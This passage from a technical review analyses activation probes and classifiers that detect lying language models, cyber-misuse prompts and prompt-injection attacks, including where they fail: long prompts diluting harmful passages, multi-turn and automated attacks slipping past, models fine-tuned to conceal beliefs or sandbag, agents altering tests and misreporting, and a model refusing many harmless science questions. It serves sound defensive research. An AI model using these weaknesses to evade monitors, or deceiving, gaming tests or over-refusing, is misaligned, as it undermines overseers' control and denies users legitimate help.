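To test whether broader training data would help, Kumar trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on the original data plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. Mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Comparing these results with the original test exaggerates the benefit of the added styles, because Kumar had also moved the 27B probe from layer 27 to layer 34. The table gives the mean over the same four unseen styles in each case.

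| Model | Standard probe, original test | Standard probe, second experiment | Probe trained on varied styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

At 27B, changing the probe's layer raised the score by about 0.44, while varying the training data raised it by only 0.06. The varied data may also have contributed to the larger gain, if they guided the choice of layer. In that case, a developer could gain a great deal from a second dataset by using it only to choose the layer, without training on it.

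Kumar considers four explanations for the original failure:

- Deception corresponds to a single direction in activation space, which a change of style easily masks.
- Deception is spread over several directions, and a simple probe captures only some of them.
- The probe detects something that accompanies deception, such as entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token.
- The training data are too narrow.

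The success on unseen styles favours the last explanation, because a linear probe worked well once it was trained on broader data. Kumar's separate tests count against the entropy explanation. Entropy's correlation with the probe scores never exceeded 0.454, and removing entropy's influence lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

The evidence on whether deception corresponds to a single direction is less clear. Kumar rejects the single-direction explanation because a probe restricted to the direction of greatest variance reached an AUROC of only 0.609 to 0.804, while one using the top five directions exceeded 0.90 on every model. But a standard linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998. The test therefore shows only that the direction of greatest variance is a poor choice. Transfer between kinds of deception provides better evidence against a single direction. At 27B,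 the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark in which models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

The probes could still be detecting a correlate of deception other than entropy. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The 4B probe scored these failed lies just as highly as successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998. Kumar concludes that the probes detect that the model has been prompted to deceive, and that the style-trained probes may just do this more robustly. Similarly, in the game experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank actual lies above honest replies. They still distinguished the instructions when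 the inserted replies stated no value and so could not differ in honesty.

A developer could use this kind of probe to detect that someone has given the model malicious instructions. It is less useful when a model starts deceiving without being told to, because there is no such instruction to detect. Luikham's instructed probes still partly carried over to uninstructed deception, so the two cases have something in common.

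### Universal and targeted probes

If the instruction largely determines what a probe learns, a developer might get better results by writing instructions for a particular kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this on Gemma 2 9B. They paired factual statements with an honest and a deceptive system prompt and inserted each statement as the model's reply, so all training data were off-policy. They left out the last five tokens of each statement. The remaining text might be "The blue whale is the", without the word that makes the sentence true or false, so the probe had to rely on the effect of the instruction.

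The researchers varied the prompts, factual statements, layers and choice of tokens across 2,000 probes. The system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the set of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Kirch and colleagues found that domain mattered much more, but the sets of statements here all consisted of short factual claims. For a probe of this design, a developer gains little from adding facts under the same instruction.

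Natarajan and colleagues next wrote prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, plus 34 rewordings of the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. They tested the probes on ten outside datasets of on-policy replies.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| General honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
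| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit for this set of probes, because the researchers ran every type-specific probe on each dataset and reported the highest score. Picking the best of many probes will produce some improvement by luck. Nearly a third of the total gain came from one part of MASK, where a probe for lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Even the matched probes fell far short of probes trained directly on examples from each outside dataset, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

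Two further experiments tested whether a developer could choose the right probe in advance. In one, the researchers picked the probe that did best on half of a dataset and checked whether it was also best on the other half. It was in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. The choice is fairly stable, but it requires labelled examples from the target dataset, and a developer who has those could use them for training.

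For the other experiment, the researchers generated a synthetic test set for each of the 16 types, so they knew in advance which probe should match. The matched probe beat the general one on 12 of the 16 sets but was among the top three on only eight, compared with three expected from random rankings. On some sets, such as evasion and forgery, many of the other probes also scored highly, so the matched probe was partly detecting deception in general. Choosing a probe in advance by type therefore helps on synthetic data, but neither experiment shows how much of the 0.108 would remain if a developer had to name the type of deception in an outside dataset before measuring the results. Matching also requires the developer to know what kind of deception to expect.

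The "universal" probe in this comparison was a narrow probe selected from many for its average performance. A probe trained on several kinds of deception at once might do better. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of true and false statement (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. Their AUROC dropped to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the domains performed about as well on each as the best individual probe.

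This result weakens the argument, made by Kumar among others, that poor transfer between domains means there is no shared direction. A suitable direction can exist even if training on one domain doesn't find it. But the joint training set included examples from every domain Ying and colleagues tested the probe on, so the result doesn't show that broad training catches a kind of lie missing from the training data.

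Ying and colleagues could explain which probes transferred using a measure of similarity between two probe directions:

similarity = (wₐᵀΣw_b) / (√(wₐᵀΣwₐ) · √(w_bᵀΣw_b)).

Here wₐ is the direction of the probe being tested, w_b is the direction of a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Including Σ gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. The measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. However, it cannot replace testing the probe on labelled examples from the new domain, because calculating w_b requires them.

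In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes jointly on several datasets and tested them on a dataset left out of training. They used Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that four open-weight models produced themselves. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on all the other datasets had a mean AUROC of about 0.92, excluding one set of lies about knowledge. The researchers did equally well without labelled lies, using a direction they built by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations for the two groups.

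More varied training data do not always help. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) retrained a standard instruction-based probe on the more varied data of Natarajan and colleagues. Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The test set contained 64 different prompts that encouraged lying, so the original probe had reached 0.84 across considerable variety despite its narrower training data.

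### Finding the directions that transfer

Adding datasets is one way to keep a probe from relying on features that only work on its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead kept a single training dataset and restricted which parts of the activations the probe could use. They trained the probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset.

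The search started with the 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which those activations vary most. It added one component at a time, keeping whichever most improved the score on the target dataset. The probe's weights still came from the role-playing data, but the search used labels from the target. The probe needed only 8 to 15 components on average to come close to one trained on the target itself. The role-playing data therefore contained enough information to fit a probe that transfers, but ordinary training gave most weight to components that did not transfer.

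Without target labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model examine the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The model described the contrast and rated how well it was likely to generalise. A probe using the 19 components with the top rating in both of two runs gave these AUROCs:

| Test dataset | All activations | Components chosen by language model | Components chosen with target labels | Gap closed |
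|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The gap closed is the improvement over the first column divided by the largest improvement possible with target labels. On the other insider-trading dataset, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

This account could explain why broader training data help. A feature specific to role-playing lowers the training error on role-playing data but not on insider trading data, so a probe trained on both is less likely to depend on it. Yoo and Skapars did not test such combinations, and they studied only one model and one training dataset. Their sandbagging result is also too weak to rely on.

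### Lies without an instruction or a trace in the text

The lies that Al Zami and colleagues had to treat separately come closest to a pure test of intent. In these, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question when it has been shown to know it. Because 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials of knowledge, flagging every such denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations, compared with 0.12 for the benchmark's standard probe.

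The researchers therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The directions from role-play did no better on them than random directions. A different direction worked on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. The researchers built it by inserting the same denial after questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could. The questions still differed between lies and honest replies, so this direction may measure something besides knowledge.

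Detection was also poor across the benchmark at strict thresholds. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, so calibration did not have to transfer between datasets. None of the six detectors evaluated this way caught at least half of the lies on any model.

To study lies that result from training, Cooney and colleagues made 13 models that hide something when asked about it, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of doing badly at maths in English. An instruction-based probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies but 0.52 on these models, where random guessing would score 0.5. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Some of the lost accuracy therefore came from the probe's threshold, which was set on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and evidently did not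 suit the new replies. If the scores for honest and deceptive replies were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold.

The probe still performed near chance when the researchers used system prompts instead of fine-tuning to produce the same concealment of gender, so fine-tuning was not the only cause of its failure. A second probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", reached 0.85 on the prompted version. Fine-tuning is therefore more likely to have caused this probe's drop to a median of 0.65 across the trained models.

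Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the threshold-setting code of an influential study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). That study had reported that its deception probe caught at least 96% of prompted lies at a 1% FPR. With the error corrected, the detection rate in the replication was 73.2%.

### The shortage of labelled strategic deception

All of these experiments depend on labels that may not mean what they appear to. Smith and colleagues identify three obstacles to labelling strategic deception.

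A model that training has rewarded for misleading a monitor may do so out of habit, much as a stick insect misleads predators without planning to. One model in the literature, trained to assess loan applications, described applicants of certain nationalities more critically while avoiding mentions of nationality, which a monitor penalised. The output alone does not show whether the model was trying to fool the monitor.

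The model may also be treating the scenario as fiction. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent must reassure the president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Gemini claimed to be Qwen, another company's model, after being told so in a system prompt, and ordinary questioning rarely made it drop the claim. Labelling the claim a lie assumes that Gemini still believed it was Gemini.

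Smith and colleagues discuss five ways around these obstacles and find none sufficient. Researchers could look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive for making them. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and Liars' Bench takes this approach. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line in a role-play counts as a falsehood.

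Researchers can label a response as deceptive when the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, states an intention to deceive. If they rely on the chain of thought alone, however, they will label any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. They also can't tell whether a detector trained on these labels would recognise unwritten deception, and future models may learn to leave their intention to deceive out of their reasoning.

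Fine-tuning can produce models that often lie about a chosen subject, but because it shapes behaviour directly, it may instil a reflex instead of a belief. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of such models and found limited evidence of the intended beliefs in most of them. For their own models, they kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, then checked whether the belief also affected unrelated tasks, such as translations into French that depend on the speaker's gender. This gives stronger labels but also favours detectors that read the reasoning. A language model that read it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, well above the probes.

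Studying agents in realistic tasks provides evidence from their actions as well as their words. A coding agent can alter a test and then report that the code passed, so its actions contradict its words in a way a chatbot's rarely can. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this approach, but realistic cases have more possible explanations, and many of these cases may turn out to be learned shortcuts.

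The last option is to train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises. Smith and colleagues object that there are too few labelled cases to test whether it has, however varied the training data. They do not claim that the approach will fail. A developer would want such a test before relying on a probe's alarm to halt a deployment, particularly if the model's behaviour otherwise looked normal.

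## Google DeepMind's cyber-misuse probes for Gemini

Security experts can label a request for help with a cyberattack more confidently than anyone can label a model's lie, so a misuse monitor's failures are easier to find. Kramár and colleagues studied the failures of activation probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that flag prompts asking for such help. The simplest probe, trained only on short prompts, missed almost every attack in very long ones. Changing how the probe combined its token scores removed most of those misses without adding any long prompts to the training data. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

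False alarms are hard to avoid in this domain because a security engineer looking for flaws in their own code may write much the same request as an attacker. Both requests also resemble ordinary coding questions, which are far more common.

### Nine error rates

Kramár and colleagues tested each monitor on four kinds of harmless prompt and five kinds of attack. They set the threshold using validation data that included only two of these nine kinds.

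| Test prompts | Error | In training | In validation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | False alarms | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| Long ordinary prompts | False alarms | No | No | 50 |
| Short hard negatives | False alarms | Yes | No | 2 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | False alarms | Yes | No | 2 |
| Short attacks | Misses | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Multi-turn attacks | Misses | Yes | No | 5 |
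| Long attacks | Misses | No | No | 5 |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | No | No | 5 |
| Automated attacks | Misses | No | No | 5 |

The short hard negatives are legitimate security questions, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The long ordinary prompts combine a user's coding request with public code on a related subject and average more than 900,000 tokens.

Even when the same kind of prompt appears in all three sets, the sources differ. Ordinary traffic comes from one Google product in the training set and from another in the validation and test sets. Setting the threshold on non-coding prompts and testing it on coding prompts shows whether it still works on traffic the developer did not anticipate.

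With only two kinds of prompt in the validation data, the rule for the threshold reduces to minimising

(50 · FPR + 5 · FNR) / 55,

where the FPR is measured on short ordinary prompts and FNR is the miss rate on short attacks. The weight of 2 for hard negatives affects only the final test score. Under this rule, it is worth accepting 0.1 percentage points more false alarms to reduce misses by 1 point. If 100 of every million requests are attacks, this amounts to about 1,000 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught.

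An appendix contradicts the table above by listing validation samples for long prompts, jailbreaks and other attacks. The results fit the table better, because one design flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. A search that gave those false alarms a weight of 50 would probably not have chosen a threshold that produced so many.

### How a long prompt dilutes a harmful passage

Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of combining a probe's token scores into one number. In the table below, xⱼ is the activation vector of token j, and yⱼ is the output of a small neural network applied to xⱼ. The vectors w, q and v are learned. A head is one pair of q and v, or a single v in MultiMax. Most of the probes have ten heads.

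| Design | Score of a prompt with n tokens |
|---|---|
| Mean | (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n |
| Attention | Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ], with j from 1 to n |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ) |
| Rolling window (one head) | maxₜ [ Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) ], with j from t − 9 to t |

Suppose that each of the 100 tokens in a harmful passage scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the mean score is above 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is 1.5 and the alarm goes off. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same passage raises the mean only from −1 to −0.9994. Ordinary differences between codebases would obscure a change that small.

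The attention probe can give the harmful tokens more weight, but the weight they need grows with the length of the prompt. For 100 harmful tokens to carry half the total weight in a 10,000-token prompt, each must have 99 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 900,000-token prompt, each must have about 9,000 times the weight. The attacks in the training data are all shorter than 10,000 tokens, so training does not require the probe to learn such a large contrast.

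MultiMax avoids dilution by keeping only the highest-scoring token for each head. But the highest score tends to increase with the number of tokens, even if all of them are harmless. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough to trigger an alarm, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at 1,000 tokens and a 59% chance at 900,000.

The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. This prevents the rest of the prompt from diluting a harmful passage, and a single stray token usually has less influence than in MultiMax.

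### Results on long prompts

The table shows the main designs alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a prompted monitor. The last column is the weighted average of all nine error rates.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
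| Rolling-window probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 38.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

The attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks, although Kramár and colleagues write that its weighting causes too many alarms on long prompts. MultiMax with 20 heads triggered far too often. The version with ten heads flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, as one would expect if each additional maximum raises the total. However, a probe trained with attention and then switched to MultiMax for testing flagged 43.97%, so the number of heads can't be the only cause.

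Despite these failures, both probes may still rank attacks above harmless prompts. MultiMax with 20 heads flagged every long attack but also most harmless long prompts, as would happen if all scores rose with length while the threshold stayed at the value set for short prompts. The attention probe's results could likewise come from a general fall in scores. An operator knows how long each prompt is and could set a separate threshold for long ones. The AUROC on long prompts alone would indicate whether that could work, but Kramár and colleagues report error rates at a single threshold.

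Training the attention probe on long prompts almost eliminated its long-context misses, but reduced its multi-turn misses only from 35.91% to 29.34%. It also took 22 times the computing resources. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to build a system that moves them in and out during training. A developer might be willing to do this for one final probe, but not for every candidate in a search. Kramár and colleagues also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score.

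The best design from that search, also trained only on short prompts, missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. This result is not fully independent, because AlphaEvolve's scoring included some long prompts. The search used a second distribution to choose the design but not to train it, much as Kumar may have done when choosing a layer for deception probes. The researchers also picked the rolling-window probe for further study after comparing test results, so its score may slightly overstate its performance.

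The difference between 3.03% and 1.34% is too small to justify the extra cost by itself. The reported miss rates are consistent with roughly seven and three misses on a test set of about 230 long attacks. Kramár and colleagues report error bars for the probes' weighted test error, but these cover only the variation between random initialisations, not the uncertainty from such a small test set.

Narrow validation data also makes it harder to choose the best initialisation. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The attention probe they kept had a test error of 3.5%, while the best of the 100 had 1.8%. Some of that gap is luck, since picking the best of 100 on the test data makes its error look lower than it really is. But validation data without long prompts also can't show which probes handle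 them well. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen probe closer to the best one.

The special probe designs help mainly under distribution shift. On public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same distribution, the plain attention probe on Gemma 2 9B had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the rolling-window version.

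### What the weighted average hides

The attention probe's test error of 3.53% looks respectable for a monitor that misses seven out of eight long attacks. Part of the explanation is how Kramár and colleagues combine the nine rates. Their formula appears to multiply each rate by its own weight, but this would give the mean probe a test error of 12.3%, twice the printed figure. The printed errors match a different calculation, which first averages within three groups:

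test error = (50 · A + 2 · B + 5 · C) / 57.

A is the average false-positive rate on short and long ordinary prompts, B is the average false-positive rate on the two kinds of hard negative, and C is the average miss rate on the five kinds of attack. Replacing 5 with 1 and 57 with 53 in the calculation also reproduces the results in an appendix on alternative weights.

Long attacks are one of five kinds in a group with a weight of 5, so they determine only 1/57 of the average error. Missing 99.13% of them adds just 1.7 percentage points to the mean probe's error. Long ordinary prompts determine 25/57, so flagging 82.14% of them adds 36 points. The average error is therefore high for a monitor that flags most long prompts, but can look tolerable for one that flags almost none.

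The effect was stronger in an earlier version of the study, which gave misses a weight of 1. The attention probe chosen with that weight missed 92.21% of long attacks and 59.85% of multi-turn attacks, yet its test error was only 0.94%. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same test error. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher one, 1.32%, although it missed only 6.06% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight to 5 because they considered the miss rates extremely high. For the rolling-window probe, the change reduced long-context misses from 9.96% to 3.03% and raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%.

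No choice of weights fully solves this problem, because a single total always lets a good result on one distribution offset a failure on another. A developer can avoid it by setting a maximum error for each distribution and rejecting any monitor that exceeds one of them. Kramár and colleagues tried hard limits on false-positive rates but found them confusing, because a tiny change in a rate near the limit could change the score a lot. This matters when ranking similar designs, but much less when deciding whether a monitor is fit to deploy.

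### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

The prompted Flash monitor made fewer multi-turn errors than the rolling-window probe, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the prompt passes. If it is at or above τ₂, the probe raises an alarm by itself. Only the prompts in between go to the language model, whose verdict is final. The average cost per prompt is then approximately

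cost of the probe + d · cost of the language model,

where d is the share of prompts between the thresholds.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They sort the prompts by probe score and calculate how the weighted error would change if the probe passed the lowest-scoring prompts or flagged the highest-scoring ones without calling the language model. The two choices are independent, so the procedure keeps moving prompts to the probe from whichever end adds less error per language-model call saved. Some of these moves reduce the error because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong, so the cascade can outperform both the probe and the language model alone.

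The cascade had its lowest weighted error when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. A cheaper setting beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost, which means sending about 2% of prompts if they are of average length. These gains are uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers drew the cost curves by varying the thresholds on the test data. They argue that this is acceptable because only one parameter varies.

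A cascade corrects the probe only where the probe's score is uncertain. A long attack's diluted score may fall well below τ₁, and Flash would then never receive the prompt. Adding a language model to the mean probe would therefore not reliably fix its failure on long prompts. Sending every long prompt to the language model would be one solution, but long prompts also take the most compute to check.

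In Cunningham and colleagues' system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, even the highest probe scores only send an exchange to the second classifier. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. If a new kind of traffic raised all probe scores, as long prompts seem to have done with MultiMax, the Google design would flag harmless prompts that no language model had checked. In Anthropic's design, the first effect would be that more exchanges went to the second classifier, which would raise running costs, but the inflated probe scores would still count for more than half of the final score. Neither design protects against a shift that lowers probe scores.

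Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that was trained on the mean score but used the highest running average in operation. It flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts. Training had not penalised brief spikes in the score, but one spike is enough to trigger an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues address this problem by averaging the scores over 16 tokens during training and giving the most weight to the positions with the highest averages, so a confident spike in a harmless conversation incurs a large penalty. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, combining the two changes worked better than using either alone.

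### Multi-turn and adversarial prompts

No monitor in the study handled multi-turn attacks well without raising many false alarms. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of the attacks and flagged 11.48% of the hard negatives, the harmless multi-turn conversations used to test for false alarms. Flash missed 13.51% of the attacks but flagged 19.67% of the hard negatives. The linear probe with the running average missed only 5.41% but flagged 75.41%. These false-positive rates are rough because they appear to come from a test set of 61 conversations, where one false alarm changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

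Unlike long prompts, multi-turn conversations were part of the training data, so training on a distribution is evidently not enough to make a probe perform well on it. One reason may be that only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, according to an appendix. Checkervarty's results for instruction-following probes suggest that each kind of conversation needs enough examples when transfer between kinds is poor. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a few hundred more multi-turn examples would help.

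The rolling-window probe missed only 2.41% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, but 42.46% of automated attacks, which a language model wrote for the study. It missed more of the plain short attacks (8.58%) than of the known jailbreaks, possibly because jailbreaks contain conspicuous wording. Flash missed 20.65% of the automated attacks. The lowest miss rate on these was 3.94%, from the MultiMax variant that flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts.

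Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Adding datasets can't fully solve this, because an attacker who learns what the monitor detects can look for attacks that none of the datasets cover.

### Refusal rates in live traffic

Google has not published a false-positive rate for its deployed probes alongside these results. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of queries during the one-month trial. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company calls this a refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, and nobody labelled the traffic. If a share p of queries is harmful, then

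flag rate = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR.

The FPR can therefore be at most 0.05% divided by 1 − p. When harmful queries are rare, this limit is barely above 0.05%, or about 500 false alarms per million harmless queries. The rolling-window probe's 0.7% on short coding prompts would mean 7,000 per million, and the best AlphaEvolve design's 0.1% would mean 1,000.

These figures do not show that Anthropic has the better probe. Anthropic's system adds a second classifier, guards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and handles all kinds of traffic, most of it unrelated to weapons. Google's coding prompts are much closer to the harm its probes are meant to detect. To estimate misses, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack Anthropic's system, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

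Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from its first classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) found that the first classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older type of system with a new threshold, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the drop therefore happened without the new architecture, though the difference in traffic samples may also have contributed.

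For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic chose a larger safety margin than for earlier models, accepting that its classifiers would block more harmless requests that come close to a prohibited subject. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic says its classifiers for cyber, biology and chemistry hand over to an older model in under 5% of sessions. This is not comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering an alarm, 4.9% of 100-query sessions would contain at least one alarm.

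False alarms may still be harder to avoid for cyber misuse than for some other domains. On a help page, Anthropic lists the classifiers with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. They cover biology, frontier model development and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but not cyber misuse.

Independent tests of Fable 5 show how much refusal rates depend on what users ask. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model refused 9% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy was 93.18% when an older Claude model answered the questions it refused and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. The difference implies that it refused at least 37% of these harmless questions. A monitor that almost never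 interrupts the average user could likewise interrupt a university chemistry department often.

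## Prompt-attack classifiers tested on datasets held out whole

Kramár and colleagues could measure their probes' weaknesses because they had test sets for kinds of prompt missing from the training data. A developer without such test sets can instead leave one available dataset out of training and test on it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran this leave-one-dataset-out test on classifiers that detect attacks on language models. The classifiers' AUROC was above 0.99 in ordinary tests but between 0.83 and 0.92 on the omitted datasets.

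### The benchmark and the procedure

Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets such as a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material such as an email or a tool's output. The harmless prompts are mostly office emails and general questions or tasks. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system message, which left six wholly malicious datasets, five wholly harmless and six mixed.

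The main classifier is a linear activation probe on the last token of the user's message. It scores each prompt from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. In the ordinary test, Fomin shuffled all the prompts, divided them into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so each dataset appeared in both training and testing. The leave-one-dataset-out test works as follows:

1. Remove one dataset completely.
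2. Train a new probe on the other 16.
3. Score the removed dataset and record the error rate at the unchanged threshold.
4. Put the dataset back and repeat until each has been left out once.
5. Pool the scores from all 17 probes to calculate AUROC.

| Monitored model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
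| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Pooling is necessary because AUROC is undefined for a dataset that is wholly malicious or wholly harmless. But pooling also means comparing scores from different probes. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC can fall even though both rank prompts well. Some of the gap may therefore come from scores that are too high or too low overall, which a new threshold could correct.

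### Why a random split overstates performance

In this benchmark, a prompt's source usually predicts its label. If a classifier identified only which dataset a prompt came from, and used that dataset's share of malicious prompts as its score, it would label about 90% of the benchmark correctly and have an AUROC of 0.97, given the sizes of the datasets. It would be useless on a new source, because its score would not depend on whether the prompt was an attack.

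The probe's 0.996 is higher, so it must also have learned to tell prompts apart within datasets. But sources are easy to recognise from the same Llama activations, since a classifier Fomin trained on them to name the dataset was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for uniform guessing among the 18 datasets.

Datasets that are wholly malicious or wholly harmless explain only part of the gap. On five datasets containing both kinds of prompt, accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower on average when the dataset was held out of training. Knowing which of these datasets a prompt came from is not enough to determine its label, but the malicious prompts in a dataset may come from different templates or authors than the harmless ones. A random split puts examples of those templates in both training and test data.

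### Results by dataset

Six datasets have official test splits, which allow a comparison between a probe trained on the same source and one that was not. The two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, with harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
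| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, with harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Office emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation, with harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions, with harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron result is the most worrying for a developer who can handle only a limited number of alarms, because the false-positive rate on these emails rises from 0.8% to 17.4% when they are left out of the training data. On Dolly, a collection of general instructions, the rate was only 0.4% even when Dolly was left out. The average over the harmless datasets would therefore be a poor guide for a company that wants to monitor email.

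Results also varied between datasets of the same type and between monitored models. The Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. It caught 99% of the tool-output injections in InjecAgent, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A developer who changes the monitored model therefore can't assume that the same datasets will remain difficult.

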